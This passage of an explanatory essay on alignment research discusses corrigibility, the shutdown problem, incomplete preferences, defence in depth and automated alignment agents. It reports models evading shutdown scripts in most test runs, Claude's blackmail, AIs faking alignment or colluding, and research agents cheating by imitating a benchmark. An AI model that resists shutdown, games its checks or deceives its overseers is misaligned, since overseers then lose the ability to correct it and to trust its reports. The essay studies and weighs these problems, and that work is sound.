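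Christiano thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. That makes the plan easier to judge than a programme whose supporters can always ask for more time.

### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

The second problem began with Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, and they studied the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. An agent's *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to make this number as high as possible on average. Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that meets five requirements:

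1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

It seems natural to reward the agent for its task if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does, but the second reward is hard to choose. Suppose the task is worth 10 and the agent expects a press with probability 50%. It can lower this probability to 10% or raise it to 90%, but the effort reduces the value of the task to 9. The table shows the agent's expected reward in each case.

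| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

The agent resists shutdown with a reward of 5 and tries to get itself shut down with a reward of 15. If it can't reach the button, it might do something alarming so that people will press it. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent always gains from this kind of manipulation if the reward is low enough or high enough. In this example, the agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulation carried no penalty, the reward would have to be exactly 10.

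One proposal is to make the agent indifferent to being shut down, by giving it as much utility for shutting down as it could have got by carrying on. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a hypothetical guard ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An ordinary AI would try to gain control of the guard or the explosives, but an AI indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to.

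With the same numbers, a fixed reward of 10 for a button press has two problems. The agent still expects 10 if the button breaks, so it would give up nothing to repair it, although Soares and colleagues want corrigible agents to repair their safety measures. Worse, the agent is indifferent only on average, not in each case. Suppose the task turns out to be worth either 20 or 0, with equal probability, and the agent finds out which before anyone decides about the button. If it can get people to press the button only when the task is worth 0, it expects (20 + 10)/2 = 15 instead of 10.

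Soares and colleagues concluded that they had no proposal that demonstrably met all their requirements, and called the problem "wide-open". They also discussed patching an agent with separate penalties for deceiving people, blocking the button and so on, which they compared to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster whose design will burn the bread. They advised against it because the agent would search for gaps in the penalties, as it would with impact penalties.

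*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) gives up the third requirement and proposes an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would press its own shutdown button. Soares and colleagues worried about this behavior as a failure, but the proposal uses it as a safety feature. An AI that couldn't reach its button might still manipulate people into pressing it, but Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious.

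### Giving up complete preferences

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) studied the failures more systematically and proved three theorems about when agents interfere with their shutdown buttons. In the first, an agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. It will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. According to the third, a patient agent will give something up now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

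Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six assumptions behind the first theorem. In plain words, they are:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It likes a higher chance of a better result.
- It does not mind if one possible result is swapped for another that it likes equally.
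- It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.
- It cares about what follows from interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

An agent that is sure to leave its button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley recommends asking of each condition whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would keep the agent safe. At first glance, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. Lakatos's class used a list of lemmas in much the same way, though Thornley wants to avoid the theorems' conclusion rather than save it as the class did with theirs.

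His later proposal drops decision theorists' usual assumption that preferences are *complete*. With complete preferences, an agent comparing two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley allows a third possibility, a *preferential gap*. If someone is indifferent between two jobs, a one-dollar raise in either job's pay would make them prefer it, but if they have a preferential gap between the jobs, they might still have no preference after the raise.

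Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they have no preference between a long working life and a short one. Suppose an agent's job is to collect coins, and compare a long life with five coins to two short lives, one with one coin and one with three. An agent with preferential gaps can lack any preference between the long life and either short one, and still prefer three coins to one. If it were instead indifferent between the long life and each short one, it would also have to be indifferent between the two short ones, and would have no reason to do its job.

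*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, starting from a game in which an AI tries to help a human whose wishes it does not fully know.

### Experiments and a safety tax

Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in gridworlds, where they collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. They scored each agent on *neutrality* and *usefulness*. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to end up with each possible game length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, and an agent that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47. Usefulness measures how many coins the agent collects compared with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on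 both.

A perfectly neutral agent still prolongs the game half the time. The hope is that it would not make any effort to do so, and resisting real people usually takes effort.

Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents achieve less, a loss he calls a *safety tax*. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game 99. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 99, but a neutral agent collects 50 on average. Both have perfect Usefulness, because each collects everything available in the game it ends up playing. As the long game offers more coins, the neutral agent's average loss grows without limit, although with two game lengths it always averages at least half of what the ordinary agent collects. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how strongly AI systems would otherwise resist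 shutdown.

Thorstad doubts that AI systems would resist being stopped when it mattered most. His dog wants to eat disgusting things, but would rather drop them when told to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep working but still prefer to stop when asked. Such an AI violates the sixth assumption, because it cares whether it has disobeyed a request. It might also take the request as evidence that continuing is dangerous, as the robot in the off-switch game does. Thorstad grants that AI systems will not always do what people want, but thinks this gives little reason to expect them to ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe.

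The most comprehensive experiment he discusses supports neither side completely. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 found a way to avoid shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to accept shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others, it still resisted in 2% of runs.

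Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether if the instructions explained how to comply. The models also stopped when told they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more then, so these models probably treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems. This is reassuring about their motives, but an agent that lets nothing interrupt its task is also hard to stop. Mythos 5, for example, sometimes continued its attack in AISI's replay despite an explicit instruction not to.

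Schlatter's three most resistant models are now old, and a series of maths problems is a very artificial setting. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into ordinary programming tasks and into records of real developers' work. It covers seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, and examines how easily they can recognise the tests. The models' stated reasons for not complying include putting their task first.

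### Impossible or only unsolved?

A counterexample that nobody can answer may mean that the goal is impossible, or only that nobody has had the right idea yet. The number of failed attempts is weak evidence either way. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for obfuscated arguments in 2020, and five years later prover-estimator debate avoided the problem for stable arguments. The ELK prize attracted 197 proposals, but ARC noticed that most of them explored approaches it had already considered, so they were not 197 independent searches, and people with similar training may all have missed the same thing.

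An impossibility theorem is much stronger evidence, but only about agents that satisfy its assumptions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that maximises a single stream of reward can meet all the criteria of Soares and colleagues in every environment of a certain broad kind. It then replaces the single reward with several in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety rewards. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that it meets four of the five criteria, with an extension for the fifth, which concerns new agents. If either approach holds up, giving up on the problem in 2015 would have been premature.

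The assumptions also have to be plausible. Thorstad criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that agents are very likely to avoid shutdown in certain new situations. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, however strangely that goal applies to new cases. Thorstad objects that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino garden snake.

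Surrender is easier to justify when an approach fails in the smallest cases, because those failures are hard to blame on a lack of computing power or cleverness. ARC had hoped that good heuristic estimates would satisfy a certain definition of accuracy, but *Research update* reports obstacles even with only a few simple arguments to take into account. ARC responded with the kind of surrender the Teacher could have accepted. It rejected the definition but kept the underlying idea, that a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable, and left open how to express it.

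Developers face a different decision from researchers, who can work on the shutdown problem for decades without solving it and do no harm. Soares and colleagues thought that if a team building a highly autonomous AI could not make it corrigible, this was "sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology". A team that plans to deploy the AI without making it corrigible should already have surrendered.

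## Where does the comparison with mathematics break down?

Lakatos's pupils disagree about whether a picture frame is a polyhedron, but they all agree that its V − E + F is 0. Alignment researchers often have no such definite point of agreement, because they have to judge whether the failure described in a story could really happen. They can also run experiments, may have to meet deadlines, can combine several imperfect safeguards, and now hand some of their research to AI systems. These differences affect how to apply the four tests of a good response: independent reason, located fault, content kept and new consequences.

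### Failure stories that nothing could refute

Breakers can be as evasive as builders. They can tell a story so vague that no observation would count against it, or use a kind of concept-stretching by calling every mistake an AI makes "misaligned".

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of telling stories that nobody can test. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training methods like today's will produce AI systems with preferences very different from ours, and that these systems, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Since no superintelligence exists, Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, do not demand evidence from one, but they say that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems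 is "functionally unfalsifiable".

Most chatbots are friendly most of the time, which looks like evidence against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained them to sound friendly, so their friendliness reveals little about their motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know from experience that very few coworkers are poisoners, but nobody has experience of AI systems far more capable than people.

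*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* accepts that the pessimists' arguments are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but adds that this doesn't make them wrong. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. points out that no known model could survive without people, so a hostile model would gain nothing by attacking people yet.

These replies are reasonable, but they limit what breakers can claim. Suppose the theory gives a 60% chance that current models will misbehave in some way, and a rival theory gives 40%. Misbehaviour then multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 1.5, and good behaviour multiplies them by two-thirds. Anyone who thinks that good behaviour is no evidence against the theory must also think that misbehaviour is no evidence for it.

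Yudkowsky and Soares do cite misbehaviour, listing six examples of "alien drives" that include Claude's blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these faults are distinctly human, and that Hitler was a real person. S.K. objects that Grok reportedly did this after being instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that almost no ordinary person would respond to that instruction in the same way. The two sides are now disputing the word "alien", much as Lakatos's class disputed "polyhedron". One reader, replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the word a red herring, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences could also cause a disaster.

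A breaker can do better by dividing a story into claims that people can test separately, as Cauchy's proof divides a conjecture into lemmas. One claim behind the book's story is that training may not distinguish the intended goal from another goal that earns the same reward. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment that supports this claim, although the book doesn't seem to mention it. Researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. After they placed the coin elsewhere, the AI kept heading for the end and usually failed to collect it. This result removes some doubt about one part of the story, but it doesn't show that a more capable AI would turn on people.

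Breakers should therefore face the four tests too. They should have a reason to find the failure plausible besides wanting to refute a proposal, name the assumption that fails, and say what they expect to observe if they are right. A story that would defeat every proposal, including any that work, has too little content to help anyone choose between them.

### What experiments can settle

Checking Euler's conjecture on more and more polyhedra could never prove it, because there are infinitely many of them. A developer only needs one kind of system, trained in a particular way, to behave well. An experiment may therefore support a method even after a breaker has refuted the general argument for it.

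Alex Turner used this difference to object to the builder and breaker game in his exchange with Demski in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. When a breaker describes a speculative danger, researchers tend to treat it as real and look for a proposal that avoids it. After several rounds, Turner thinks, they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and have abandoned simple methods that might have worked.

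For example, Turner complains that people often take the possibility of wireheading to mean that ordinary training by reward won't work. He would rather ask which training conditions cause a system to model its feedback precisely, because researchers can investigate that now.

Turner agrees that if researchers had to commit to a plan tomorrow, they should add up their current probabilities for the dangers. But if they have time to learn more, they shouldn't reject a method over an uncertainty that experiments could reduce. Suppose a simple method has a 30% chance of working. Researchers shouldn't rely heavily on it tomorrow, but if a month of tests could show whether it works, dropping it today would be a mistake.

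Demski replied that the game already allows for this. He thinks of it as a search in which a counterexample makes a proposal less promising without ruling it out, so researchers can still test it, or come back to it if they get stuck elsewhere. Turner then conceded that he was criticising the way he remembered people playing the game, not an ideal version of it. His criticism therefore doesn't apply to the method itself, but researchers may still have the habit he described.

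Demski still doubted that tests on today's systems reveal much about far more capable ones. He compared relying on them to working out what lies beyond the next hill by looking only at the near side. He would consider the problem of deceptive systems basically solved if someone found a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out networks that model their own training. But he doubted that two obvious measures would work, because even a simple program that does complex tasks is likely to model the world in some depth.

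Turner answered that a breaker could raise the same worry about any training signal, even a perfect one, so no training signal would be safe. Demski had already partly reached this conclusion. He expected that developers would need training methods that examine a network's internals as well as its outputs.

An experiment can therefore make it unnecessary for a builder to find the fault in an argument, but only for systems like those tested. To extend the result to more capable systems, the builder needs a reason to expect them to behave similarly, and a breaker can look for counterexamples to that reason.

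### Working to a deadline

Cauchy published his theorem on continuous functions 26 years before Seidel found the condition it was missing, and the delay caused no disaster. Alignment researchers may not have that long. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, worries that AI systems will rapidly speed up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce.

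Abel's retreat to power series looks better when there is a deadline. People who followed his advice in 1826 had a version of the theorem they could rely on, while nobody repaired the general version for another 21 years.

Carlsmith recommends a comparable retreat. Developers could first aim for an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, then use it to help align a superintelligence. He argues that building the first AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier.

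Beta could stay with convex solids indefinitely, but a developer who keeps to a safe domain may lose business to one who doesn't. Dung and Mai illustrate the problem with an extreme proposal to build only AI systems as weak as those of 2010. Such systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but too many people would gain by building stronger ones. Narrowing a claim gains time only if developers stay within the narrower domain.

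Barnett and colleagues think people will have time to correct their mistakes. Cars and planes became safer because engineers built successive versions and fixed what went wrong, and they say language models became much more controllable in the same way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this process stops working once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody gets a second try. They compare such an AI to a space probe, which engineers often cannot repair after launch.

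Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp boundary. They point out that Microsoft can't easily take over the world, even though nobody can easily switch it off. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar intermediate stage, in which people can observe problems and correct them.

Their argument has a hidden lemma, that a dangerous fault in a system will become apparent while people can still correct it. S.K. offers a counterexample from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which an AI becomes misaligned at an intermediate stage and nobody notices, because researchers cannot read its reasoning. Researchers could test the lemma in existing systems by deliberately training a fault into one and seeing whether colleagues who don't know about the fault can detect it.

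Urgency is a good reason to restrict what developers deploy. Demski goes further and says that an untrained person with one day to design a bridge should probably not deliver a design at all. But urgency is a weaker reason to stop theoretical work, because a retreat is only useful if the new domain is safe. For example, the quantilizer's retreat to plans from a trusted source came with a proof of how much risk remained.

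### Safeguards that cover for one another

Ten flawed proofs of a theorem do not add up to a sound one, but a safeguard that sometimes fails can still be useful if another one works in those cases. Engineers call this use of several safeguards *defence in depth*. Nuclear power stations, for example, have emergency procedures as well as reliable reactors.

Dung and Mai show how much combining safeguards could help. If safety depends on one safeguard that fails 1% of the time, the risk is 1%. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. But if they always fail in the same cases, the risk is 10%, the same as with just one of them.

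Even a small overlap in what causes the safeguards to fail can greatly increase the total risk. If there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten safeguards, the total risk is at least 1%, which is a hundred million times what it would be if the failures were independent.

To estimate the overlap between real methods, Dung and Mai chose seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, and considered every combination. They relied on published research and their own reasoning, and did no experiments. Besides human feedback and debate, they examined:

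- *AI feedback*, in which a second AI rates answers according to written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training*, in which a more capable AI learns from a less capable supervisor.
- *Iterated amplification*, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, which then learn from the combined result.
- *Representation engineering*, in which researchers find and alter patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
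- *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals.

The table summarises their discussion.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI, possibly debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate, Scientist AI |
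| AI pretends to be aligned from early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, iterated amplification, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate, iterated amplification, possibly Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes an AI misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
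| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit the way developers already train chatbots, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Using all three may therefore give little more protection than using one. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last condition in the table could make both fail. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, though nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice.

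They call their analysis exploratory, and some of their judgements are open to question. For example, they say that debate can expose an AI that only pretends to be aligned, because a theorem shows that honest debaters succeed. But nobody has shown that real debates meet the theorem's conditions. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is, or whether two techniques that share a weakness would fail in exactly the same cases.

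Defence in depth makes exception-barring more respectable, because no single method has to cover every case. It also makes the test of located fault more important. People can choose a useful second safeguard only if they know when the first one fails, so a proposer who explains away a failure may hide the fact that both safeguards fail in the same cases.

### AI systems as builders and judges

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the builder's job to AI agents. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It could then improve its method or borrow from the others, for up to 48 hours.

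The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closed. The best method for each fault closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the methods still worked on larger models.

The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas.

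Chen and colleagues built in several checks that resemble Lakatos's standards:

- Agents had to describe a method in writing before they saw its score, so they could not reinterpret it afterwards as the Teacher refused to do with "I meant".
- The researchers rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks, which discouraged the agents from giving up content.
- The unseen benchmark tested whether a method had consequences beyond the cases it was designed for.
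- Other AI systems acted as breakers, by checking the agents' code for rule-breaking and by staging conversations to provoke misbehaviour in the trained model.

The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some in which agents built training data that imitated the benchmark. They excluded all the runs with cheating, a repair as ad hoc as one of Delta's definitions.

These problems were relatively easy to automate because they had benchmarks. The same is true of weak-to-strong training, where Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that agents closed 97% of a measured gap for about $18,000. But *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that, in three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact, agents often misunderstood the purpose of a task while improving its score. They also produced so much jargon-filled output that researchers who read it often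 formed wrong impressions.

AI models are much worse at judging proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They then selected 92 pairs in which a researcher confidently preferred one proposal to the other. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did about as well as guessing.

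Experts disagree too, which is part of the difficulty. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, and scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

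But the models also made identifiable mistakes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite a warning in their instructions. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

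An AI would probably find it even harder to tell whether a response to a counterexample is progress or evasion. Delta's definitions and Seidel's uniform convergence both exclude awkward cases, so a judge that only checked whether the counterexample was gone would treat them alike. To tell them apart, the judge would have to find the step in the proof that needs the condition and understand what people want the theorem for. The evidence may also come late. Others had proposed the stability condition for debate before complexity theorists connected it to a quantity they already knew. Developers could train a judge on experts' ratings, but it might learn to reward whatever persuades experts, including good evasions.

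Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs than about conceptual research, which they mostly have to evaluate by thinking about it. He hopes AI systems can do a great deal of experimental work first and so improve the methods for evaluating the rest. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* doubts that training on experimental feedback alone would make an AI good at conceptual work, except by luck. The reader expects developers to work on this ability anyway, because ordinary science depends on conceptual work too.

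*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make similar mistakes, so someone who treats a hundred of their results as independent evidence will be far too confident.

Combining results better would not help if all the agents had started with the wrong question. A reader of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compares this to aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Engineers had checked the automation against its specification, but outside human-factors researchers had to point out how it could confuse pilots.
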